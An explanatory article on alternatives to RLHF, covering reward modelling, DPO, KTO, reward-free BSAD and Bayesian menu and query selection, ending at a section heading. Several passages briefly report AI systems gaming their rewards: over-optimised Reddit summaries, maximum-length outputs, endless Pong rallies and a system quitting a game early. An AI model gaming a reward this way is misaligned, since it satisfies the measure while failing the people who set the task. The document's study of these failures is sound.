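# Alternatives to RLHF that need less human feedback: menus of actions and other methods without a reward model

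## How pairwise reward modelling works and what it asks of people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define a good scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition can lead the robot to score well while ruining the egg, a failure researchers call reward hacking. In RLHF, people instead compare two attempts and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to predict what people would prefer, and the system is then trained to produce behaviour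 that the reward model scores highly.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two research groups independently proposed learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards in 2011. The name RLHF appeared about a decade later, and ChatGPT made the method famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one of several stages in training current language models, with developers also training on written examples and, where software can check an answer, on the result of the check.

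RLHF requires a lot of work from people, and it depends on a model of their preferences that can be wrong. Some alternatives remove the reward model, and others ask people fewer or easier questions. Methods that show a person a short menu of candidate actions and let them pick one can do either or both. Removing the reward model doesn't necessarily reduce the human feedback needed. The best evidence for this is the early history of RLHF, when the reward model was introduced to save people work.

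### From comparisons to a trained policy

Training starts from a system that already behaves passably. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers took GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text, and fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with answers that contractors had written. The result was a first policy, the rule or model a system uses to choose what to do.

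Next the developers sample two or more outputs from the policy for the same prompt and ask a person which is better. They ask for comparisons because people are good at them. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips of behaviour much more consistently than they scored them, and Lambert points out that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

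The developers then fit the reward model, usually a language model whose final layer they have swapped for one that outputs a single number, $r$. The link between that number and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things on the basis of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers output A to output B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the gap matters. Elo ratings in chess also use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance of winning.

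Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose. If the person picked A, the penalty is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the person picked B, it is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and the correction to the gap between the two scores is 2.7 times as strong. People sometimes make mistakes even when one option is obviously better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

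In the last step the developers train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They do not let it chase the score without limit. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, the quantity that the policy learns to maximise is, in its basic form,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from it. An output that the new policy produces a hundred times as readily as the starting model did loses 4.6β points of reward, since log 100 is about 4.6. On average over outputs the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, which is why the literature calls it a KL penalty.

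The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on only a small sample of judgements, covering a narrow range of outputs. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. As the researchers weakened the penalty step by step, predicted reward rose, but past a certain point people judged the summaries to be worse. One post came from a 28-year-old man who wondered if he was too old to take up gymnastics, and an over-optimised summary of it begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". A milder distortion remained even in the good models, which wrote summaries of the maximum length allowed because the labellers tended to prefer longer ones.

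A related problem arises when all the comparisons come from early in training. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model this way for the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Developers therefore collect new comparisons from people as the policy improves. Lambert says that preference data works best when the outputs come from the current family of models, and that Meta collected such data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

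### Picking one option from several

A menu usually has more than two entries. The Plackett–Luce model extends the same formula to a single pick from $k$ options:

$$P(i \text{ from the menu}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + \dots + e^{r_k}}$$

With four options that score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the predicted shares are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. With $k = 2$, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The formula also covers a complete ranking, modelled as a series of picks in which the person takes the best option, then the best of what remains, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of the picks.

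The formula assumes that the odds between two options never depend on what else is on offer, which matters a good deal for menus. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, B gets 27% of the picks. When a reworded copy of A that also scores 2 is added, the formula gives B about 16%. But a person who liked B better than A has no reason to switch because A appears twice, so B's real share should stay near 27%. A system that learns from menus full of near-duplicates will therefore draw the wrong conclusion about B. People's preferences also shift with the way a screen displays the choices, a point that Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, takes from research on human–computer interaction.

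### How many labels the early systems used

Christiano and colleagues worked with eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. Each robot task took 700 queries and each game 5,500, requiring between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

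With 700 answers, the simulated robots nearly matched systems trained on the true reward. Results on the games were weaker. The system learned substantially on most of them and equalled the ordinary method on a few, but on Qbert the version trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. The team also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using 900 queries in under an hour. The experiments were small, with only one run for each result that used real human feedback, and the researchers themselves answered the queries for two of the robot tasks and for the backflip.

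So few answers were enough because people judged less than 1% of what the systems did, and the reward model scored the rest. In some earlier work, the system learned only while a human trainer was giving feedback, which is impractical for a game that takes thousands of hours to master. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a separate reward model cut the amount of interaction with people by a factor of roughly a thousand, so a method without one needs another way to achieve that reduction.

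The language-model projects that followed needed more labels, but they also used a reward model to limit how much people had to label. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the paper on the Reddit project, came with a dataset of more than 64,000 comparisons, for which OpenAI hired about 80 contractors. The policy then wrote a million summaries during training, and the reward model scored them all, giving around fifteen scores for every human comparison.

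Most people who call RLHF expensive have InstructGPT in mind. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor rated four to nine outputs from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about each one (such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement), and then ranked them all, with ties allowed. The reward model's training set covered 33,207 prompts. Four outputs make six pairs and nine make 36, so the set contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. The reinforcement-learning stage used a further 31,144 prompts without human labels.

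Thirty-six pairs from one ranking are worth much less than 36 new questions because the pairs overlap heavily, though they also cost much less to collect. When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt as a group instead. To limit costs, the team had most items judged by just one person each.

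The team measured success by contractors' preferences. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many.

### The four parts of the feedback burden

Papers report the number of answers people give, but this number can mislead on its own. A fair account of the feedback burden, the human effort that a method takes, also includes the time per answer. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as an earlier line of research that showed people whole runs of behaviour, but used less than ten times as much human time because their clips were so short.

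Some comparisons also require expertise, which makes them more expensive. Almost anyone can judge a backflip, but the InstructGPT contractors had to show that they agreed with the researchers on rankings and on what counted as sensitive content, then learn a long set of instructions. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about $36 of work at the US minimum wage. Lambert's estimate for 2026 is a dollar or more for one human preference judgement, and sometimes more than ten, so 5,000 would cost thousands of dollars. A judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent, which is why many developers now use AI feedback for a large share of the work. Answers from physicians cost even more per answer than ordinary human judgements, even if a method needs only a few.

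Reward models and menus differ most in whether the human effort ends after training or continues in use. A reward model requires nearly all of its human effort before deployment, and can then score any number of outputs with nobody present. Kaufmann and colleagues regard this as the key to making the approach practical, because the person need not be there continuously and the system never has to stop and wait. Developers need fresh comparisons when they build the next model, but the user has no part in that work.

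People give feedback through a menu while they are using the system. If a thousand users each picked from a menu twenty times a day, they would make 20,000 picks daily and pass the 33,207 rankings used to train InstructGPT's reward model on the second day. By count alone, the menu seems to need much more feedback than the reward model.

That comparison is not quite fair, because some of those picks replace decisions the person was going to make anyway. A doctor has to choose a treatment with or without a list, and a good list may save time. The person picking also knows what they want, whereas InstructGPT's contractors had to infer what a customer meant from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the inference could be wrong. But a menu is no use for a job that has to run overnight, or for a robot that makes many small decisions every second. Whether a menu or a reward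 model takes less human effort depends mostly on how often the system acts and whether a person would have been deciding anyway.

### What "no reward model" can mean

To choose among actions, a system generally needs a score for how good each one is. That score can come from very different sources, and the phrase "no reward model" leaves unclear which of them a method has given up.

In RLHF, the reward comes from a trained model of human preference. InstructGPT's reward model predicts which output a small group of contractors would rank higher, without modelling each contractor separately. Lambert says such a model reduces many dimensions of preference to a single scale, and adds that reinforcement learning assumes stable rewards, whereas people's preferences drift. When comparing the alternatives, a method counts as reward-model-free if its developers don't train a separate model of this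 kind.

An outcome measure records what happened, such as how much land escaped a fire, whether a patient lived, or whether a program passed its tests. A system can train on an outcome measure with ordinary reinforcement learning and no reward model. Nobody needs to compare outputs, though somebody has to decide what to measure. Reward hacking is still possible. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a system that quit a game early to avoid losing points. In a hybrid approach, developers train what Lambert calls an outcome reward model, which predicts whether an answer will turn out correct rather than whether people will prefer it.

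The number can also come from a belief about one user's utility function, which assigns a value to each option. Suppose a travel assistant starts with a 50% probability that a customer cares more about speed than price. It offers her a fast, expensive train and a slow, cheap one. A customer who cares more about speed would pick the fast train 73% of the time, and one who cares more about price would pick it 27% of the time, so if she picks it, the probability that she cares more about speed rises to 73%. The arithmetic is the same as in Bradley–Terry, but nobody has labelled thousands of examples or trained a network on them. Such a method counts as reward-model-free, though in an ordinary sense it does model what the customer wants. Its theoretical basis is also different. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which justifies utility functions, concerns a single agent with consistent preferences,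 while a reward model pools the judgements of many people who disagree. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

### Four ways to ask people for less

Developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, as in Direct Preference Optimization. This removes the reward model and a lot of engineering, but someone still has to supply the comparisons.

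Researchers can try to reduce the amount of feedback needed by choosing the pair or menu whose answer would teach the system most. Christiano and colleagues tried a crude version of this in 2017. They trained several reward models and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random, so selecting questions this way does not always reduce the feedback needed.

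A system can also request human input only when its confidence is low and act alone otherwise. The number of requests then depends on how hard the situations are, and safety depends on how well the system's confidence matches how often it is right.

Finally, developers can use choices that people make anyway, such as accepting or rejecting a suggestion in a code editor. These choices take people almost no extra effort and arrive in large numbers, but they are harder to interpret than deliberate comparisons. A programmer may reject a good suggestion because she was in the middle of typing something else.

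## Training directly on comparisons: Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons without first fitting a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* by solving the RLHF objective mathematically. The solution is a formula that gives the highest-scoring policy for any reward and any drift penalty. The formula can be rearranged to give the reward for which a particular policy would be the best. Developers can therefore adjust the policy until the reward it implies fits people's choices.

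### The derivation

In its last step, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus the drift penalty, whose strength is β. Suppose for now that the reward $r$ is known. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by a factor that grows with the reward. It then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why no policy does better, solve the formula for $r$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

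$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

Developers can't use the formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of a hundred tokens. But solving for the reward gives

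$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two rewards. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$ and it cancels. What remains is easy to compute, since a language model can report how probable it finds any piece of text. DPO puts the policy in training in the place of π* and applies the same penalty as reward modelling does. For a chosen output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$, the loss is

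$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each of the two terms inside the brackets acts as the reward of one output, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

### One pair in numbers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model gives A 20% of the time and B 80%, the true rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B, and β is 1. Multiplying 0.2 by e² gives 1.48, and multiplying 0.8 by e gives 2.17. Dividing each by their sum, 3.65, gives the best policy, which chooses A 40% of the time and B 60%. The log-ratios are log(0.40/0.2), about 0.70, and log(0.60/0.8), about −0.30. They differ by 1, the same as the difference between the true rewards. B remains more common even though people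 prefer A, because the drift penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. With β at 0.1, the best policy would choose A more than 99.9% of the time.

In practice nobody knows the rewards, so training uses only the choices. At the start the policy equals the starting model, so both log-ratios are zero, the implied chance that a person picks A is 50%, and the penalty is 0.69. If the person picks A, the update makes A more likely and B less likely. Once A is at 40% and B is at 60%, the implied chance is 73% and the penalty is 0.31.

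The policy settles there only if people pick B the other 27% of the time. If the dataset has only one judgement of this pair, that judgement does not stop the gap from growing further. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists overfitting to noisy labels and a bias towards long answers as weaknesses of DPO. It attributes the overfitting to the lack of a separate reward model, which would have a smoothing effect.

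### Less computation, the same comparisons

DPO needs the same human comparisons as RLHF, but the training that follows is simpler. It doesn't require training a second network, generating text during training, or keeping reinforcement learning stable. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), this simplicity has made DPO the most widely adopted method of preference training.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO against RLHF on summarising Reddit posts, training both on the comparisons that OpenAI had collected for its own summarisation project. The RLHF version used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this purpose. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. Human judges who compared the two methods' summaries side by side preferred DPO's in 58% of cases. These are good results for a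 much simpler method, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, but they don't show that DPO could have worked with fewer comparisons.

DPO may even need more human feedback than RLHF, because a reward model can score outputs that no person has judged, whereas standard DPO learns only from the labelled pairs. In online DPO, developers sample new pairs from the policy as it improves, but someone has to label those too.

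Many DPO projects use little or no human labelling because a machine supplies the labels. The developers of OLMo 2, an open language model, had an AI judge rank the answers for the DPO training of its one-billion-parameter version. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) adapted that dataset using a simpler rule, which treats the answer from the larger of two models as the better one. Training ran for a thousand steps of 128 pairs each, with no human comparisons. A reward model could train on the same machine-made labels, so the saving comes from the labels rather than from DPO.

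### What theory says about the number of comparisons

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derived bounds on how far each method falls short of the best achievable reward. They studied a simplified setting in which rewards are weighted sums of fixed features and policies have a similarly simple form. With $n$ comparisons, $d_R$ weights in the reward model and $d_P$ weights in the policy, the shortfalls are of the order

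$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

plus, for both methods, a cost from the drift penalty. That cost grows with β, so a developer using DPO can't make β very large or very small. The best compromise brings DPO's shortfall to the order of $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. The methods then differ only in the number of weights they have to learn. If the reward has a tenth as many weights as the policy, RLHF needs roughly a tenth as many comparisons for the same shortfall. If β stays fixed and the numbers of weights are equal, DPO does better once comparisons far outnumber weights, and RLHF does better when they are scarcer, which Nika and colleagues consider the usual situation for large language models.

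The result reverses when the reward model is too simple to express what people want. RLHF then has a constant error that no amount of data removes, while lowering β as the dataset grows can reduce DPO's error.

These bounds leave open whether RLHF keeps any advantage when the two models are the same size. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) constructed a case in which it does. A model writes two tokens, first $a$ and then $b$, each with $d$ features. The reward for the first token is sparse, meaning that it depends on only $k$ of those features, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The reward for the second token is a single feature of the finished pair, defined to vary with all $d$ features of the first token.

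A reward model scores the finished pair, so it can compute the second token's reward from that one feature. Only the $k$ weights that matter for the first token remain to be learned. A DPO policy generates the first token before the second, so the probability it gives each first token must include the expected reward from the second. That expected reward depends on all $d$ features, so the sparsity is lost.

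In the resulting bounds, the reward model's squared error on the gaps between rewards is at most of the order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, and DPO's is at least of the order $d/n$. Suppose there are $d = 10{,}000$ features, of which $k = 10$ matter. Ignoring constant factors, with $n = 20{,}000$ comparisons the reward model's error is at most about 0.07 and DPO's is at least 0.5. With 100,000 comparisons, the bounds are about 0.03 and 0.1. They are equal at about 1.1 million comparisons, and beyond that the theorem no longer guarantees the reward model an advantage.

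The construction gives the reward model some advantages. Shi and colleagues treat the weights for the second token as known, and they fit the reward with a technique that favours sparse solutions. They believe that real rewards are often simple or sparse, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether they are right.

Shi and colleagues also asked what happens when comparisons are unlimited but the models are imperfect. A policy class is the set of policies a network could represent, and a reward class is the set of reward functions a reward model could represent. A class is misspecified if it doesn't contain the right policy or reward function.

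| Policy class contains the best policy | Reward class contains the true reward | Result with unlimited comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the best policy |
| No | Yes | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| Yes | No | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| No | No, and both classes are equally expressive | RLHF and standard DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
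| No | No, and one class is more expressive | Either method can win |

One of their examples shows that RLHF can outperform DPO when only the policy class is too small. There are three possible answers: two have a reward of 12 each, and the third has a reward of 0. The policy can only shift probability between the two good answers, and the bad answer's log-probability is always halfway between theirs. DPO fits all the comparisons at once, and because people are split evenly between the good answers, it gives each of the three answers a third of the time. RLHF, given the true rewards, finds the best available policy, which gives one of the good answers 87% of the time and the bad answer 12% of the time. Online DPO ends up with the same poor policy as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling method designed to speed up its learning.

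It is hard to know in advance which case applies to a real system. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a policy of up to 175 billion parameters, which suggests a weaker reward class. But Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's task is harder because it has to account for the rest of the answer at every token, so a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size.

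### Experiments with the same labels

Shi and colleagues compared the two approaches on equal numbers of labels. They trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters either with DPO or as a reward model, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety and quality of answers. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model increasingly outperformed the reward implied by the DPO policy, both at judging which answer was better and at judging which was safer. The model is tiny by current standards, and the test measured how well each method learned the reward, not the quality of the text a finished system would write.

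Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found mostly the same result in a larger test, reported in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained explicit reward models and DPO-style implicit ones from the same six language models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss. They then measured how often each ranked new pairs of answers correctly. After training on general chat, the implicit models did worse on new examples of the same kind and on answers paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, the implicit models did as well or better.

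Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how each model computes its score. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of an answer, which tends to be similar for answers that mean the same thing. An implicit one adds up the log-probabilities of the exact tokens, and raising the score of one wording can lower the score of another with the same meaning. In a small controlled test, they trained both kinds on four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing. Both ranked the original wordings perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit models were still perfect and the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

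They also ruled out a popular alternative explanation, that implicit models struggle because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. When the task was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, the implicit models recognised correct routes 99% of the time but couldn't produce any.

The results for finished policies are harder to interpret. DPO outperformed PPO in the 2023 experiment on writing positive film reviews, and Shi and colleagues attribute this to PPO's weak reward model. But DPO also outperformed a version of PPO that used the true reward, so at least part of PPO's worse performance came from the reinforcement learning.

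With very few labels, DPO may barely improve a model. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tested DPO with 65 to 325 pairs on a small model already trained on sonnets. The largest gain was 0.28 points, from a starting score of about 41.5, on a measure of overlap with the original poems. The largest set of pairs, which reused the same 65 prompts, gave no gain. The study didn't test a reward model trained on the same pairs, so it doesn't show which method works better with so little data.

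### Doing without any estimate of reward

DPO drops the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and an implied reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) proposed an algorithm that estimates no reward at all. They argue that the reward-model stage may be unnecessary because reward models overfit the comparisons they are trained on and score unfamiliar behaviour inaccurately.

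Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD), starts from the last decision in a task and works backwards. To compare two actions in a situation, it runs the task several times with each action, following the best policy it has found for the later steps. A person then says which batch of runs went better on average. BSAD repeats this until it has enough evidence that one action beats all the others, does the same for every situation at that step, and then moves one step back. Zhang and colleagues prove that it finds the optimal policy with any desired probability below 1. They also show that it needs a similar number of runs to ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward.

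The person has to judge batches because single runs can mislead. Suppose one action has a 1% chance of earning 100 points and otherwise earns 0.9, while another always earns 1 point. The first earns about 1.9 points on average, but it loses 99% of comparisons between single runs. Each batch needs about 70 runs for the first action to win more than half the comparisons.

The proof assumes that the person compares the averages of such batches without error, though Zhang and colleagues say the analysis extends to noisier answers. It also assumes that one policy is best in every situation, that each situation has a single best action, and that the system is free to experiment until it has reached every situation often enough. The number of situations must also be small, because the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of situations and to the cube of the number of actions.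 For a language model, every token is an action and every unfinished text is a situation, so a vocabulary of 50,000 gives 2.5 billion possible situations after two tokens. BSAD shows that learning from people's preferences doesn't strictly require a reward estimate, but in most applications it would need far more human feedback than a reward model does.

### Single good-or-bad labels

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also reduces the work by changing the question people answer. They only need to label each output as good or bad. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

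KTO uses the same log-ratio as DPO, written here as $\ell = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$. In place of a second output, it compares $\ell$ with a baseline $z_0$, the policy's average drift from the starting model. Training maximises

$$\sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0)) \text{ for a good output}, \qquad \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \ell)) \text{ for a bad one}$$

with optional weights for how much each kind of label should count. In the example with two answers, the policy that gives A 40% of the time has a baseline of about 0.11. If a person has labelled A good and B bad, the two values are about 0.64 and 0.60, up from 0.5 each at the start. Drifting away from the starting model across the board doesn't help, because the baseline rises too.

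Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO by splitting each comparison into two labels, good for the chosen output and bad for the rejected one. On models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. They also cut the training data by 72% by giving KTO only one output per prompt from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. The resulting model beat reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO. The margins of error overlap, which suggests that KTO did about as well with much less data.

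The researchers also found that KTO still outperformed DPO on one model after they discarded 90% of the good examples. Because they kept all the bad ones, the total number of labels fell by only 45%.

Ethayarajh and colleagues say that such labels are cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons, which is plausible because a person reads one answer instead of two. Their experiments don't show how much cheaper, because all the labels came from preference datasets and the researchers didn't time people giving single labels. The people who made those comparisons also had a second answer to judge against. Someone who sees only one answer has to decide what counts as good enough, so a strict labeller and a lenient one may disagree about it even if they would rank any two answers the same way.

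KTO makes the most sense where good-or-bad labels already exist, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For data that consist of comparisons, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better if the judgements are consistent, and KTO if they are noisy or contradictory. KTO gives little weight to examples that strongly conflict with what the model has learned, which protects it from mistaken labels but can also make it ignore difficult, correctly labelled examples.

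## Choosing from a set: when the best menu is also the best question

DPO and its relatives learn from whatever answers people have given, but a system can also save people work by choosing carefully what to ask them. When it shows someone a menu, the menu should contain something the person will like, and the person's pick should teach the system as much as possible. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that if people pick accurately, the best menu of a given size for a single round is also a best question of that size. The two aims therefore don't conflict within a round, even though the first favours options that already look good and the second seems to favour options the system is unsure about. A longer paper, *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (Viappiani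 and Boutilier, 2020), adds a version without probabilities, several algorithms and a set of simulations.

The setting is a recommender system, such as a website for finding a flat. The system assigns a probability to each utility function the user might have, and updates those probabilities after every pick.

### What a menu is worth

Suppose there are three types of user, all equally likely, and four options:

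| Option | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

If the system can recommend only one option, it should recommend C, which is worth 6 to everyone. If it can show two, the user takes whichever she prefers. If it shows A and C, a type 1 user takes A, worth 10, and the other two types take C, worth 6, for an average of 7.33. The pair B and C does equally well, and no pair does better.

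Viappiani and Boutilier call this average the expected utility of selection (EUS). For a menu $S$ and a user who always picks her favourite, it is

$$\mathrm{EUS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x \in S} u(x)\right]$$

where $u(x)$ is the value of option $x$ to the user and the average runs over the utility functions she might have.

The best menu of three is A, B and D, with an EUS of 9.67. It leaves out C, the best single recommendation, because the other three already include every type's favourite. Listing the options with the highest averages, as many websites do, can therefore produce a poor menu. Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate this with four laptops and two equally likely kinds of buyer, video editors who care only about speed and travelling executives who care only about battery life. Two of the laptops are moderate on both counts, with an average value of 0.55 each. The other two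 have opposite strengths, each excellent on one count and terrible on the other, and average 0.525. The extreme pair has an EUS of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the moderate pair.

### Why the best menu is a best question

Now suppose the system uses the menu only as a question. The user says which option she likes best, and the system then recommends something, which need not be on the menu. The value of the question is the average value of that recommendation, which the papers call expected posterior utility (EPU):

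$$\mathrm{EPU}(S) = \sum_{x \in S} P(x \text{ is picked}) \, \max_{y} \, \mathbb{E}[u(y) \mid x \text{ is picked}]$$

The expected value of information (EVOI), a standard measure in decision theory of how much a question helps, is the expected value of the best recommendation after the answer minus the value of the best recommendation without the question.

If the system asks "A or C?", a user who says A must be type 1, so the system recommends A, worth 10. A user who says C is type 2 or type 3. For those two types, B averages 5, C averages 6 and D averages 4.5, so the system recommends C. A third of users get 10 and two thirds get 6 on average, so the overall average is again 7.33. The EVOI is 1.33, since the system could have achieved 6 without asking.

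| Menu | Value as a menu (EUS) | Value as a question (EPU) |
|---|---|---|
| C, D | 7 | 7 |
| A, C | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| A, C, D | 8.33 | 9.67 |
| A, B, C | 8.67 | 9.67 |
| A, B, D | 9.67 | 9.67 |

The proof has two steps. The first is that using a set as a question is always worth at least as much as using it as a menu. After the user picks an option, the system can recommend that option, which gives her what she would have got from the menu. If it knows of something better, it can recommend that instead.

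The second step turns any question into a menu that is at least as good. The new menu, $T(S)$, contains what the system would recommend after each possible answer. For the question "A, B or C?", the system recommends A after A and B after B. Only type 3 users pick C, so it recommends D after C, and the new menu is A, B and D. A user choosing from this menu can always take the item the system would have recommended to her, or another item if she likes it better. So the new menu's EUS is at least the old question's EPU, and here both are 9.67.

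Let $S^*$ be the best menu of size $k$ and $S$ any other set of that size. Putting the steps together gives

$$\mathrm{EPU}(S^*) \ge \mathrm{EUS}(S^*) \ge \mathrm{EUS}(T(S)) \ge \mathrm{EPU}(S)$$

The middle inequality holds because no menu beats $S^*$. No question of the same size therefore beats it either.

The best question is not always the best menu. No question is better than "A, B or C?", since the answer reveals the user's type, but as a menu it gives type 3 users only 6. In the laptop example, any two laptops make a perfect question because either answer reveals the buyer's type, but the value of the pairs as menus ranges from 0.6 to 1.0. A designer who wants both properties should therefore look for the best menu. This search is also easier, because computing EUS doesn't require finding a new best recommendation for every possible answer.

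The result is useful because people can leave at any time. A shopper may take something from the first list or look through five, and the system doesn't need to predict which. The proof also shows that the system doesn't need to include imaginary products in its questions, since every item on the new menu is one it could recommend.

### A version without probabilities

Sometimes a system has no sensible probabilities to start from, only limits on what the user might want. Viappiani and Boutilier then measure a recommendation by its maximum regret, the most the user could lose by accepting it instead of her favourite. For a menu, the loss is the gap between her favourite among all options and her favourite on the menu:

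$$\max_{u} \left[ \max_{y} u(y) - \max_{x \in S} u(x) \right]$$

where $u$ ranges over every utility function that fits what the system knows. For a question, they take the answer that leaves the system worst off and ask how much regret its next recommendation could still cause. The same two-step argument shows that the menu with the lowest maximum regret is also a best question by this measure.

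Their example has five items, each scored on two features: (0.35, 0.68), (0.9, 0.2), (0, 0.75), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.3). A user's utility is a weighted average of the two scores, and the system knows nothing about the weights. The safest single recommendation is the fifth item, with a maximum regret of 0.5, although no user would like it best. The safest pair is the first and fourth items, with a maximum regret of 0.07. The maximum regret is also 0.07 if the system asks which of the two the user prefers and then uses the answer to recommend an item. Asking about the third and fifth items works equally well, but a user who had to choose one of those two could lose 0.5 in utility.

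This version has no natural way to handle mistakes. Each pick rules out every utility function that disagrees with it, so a single mistaken pick can rule out the true one.

### When people pick the wrong option

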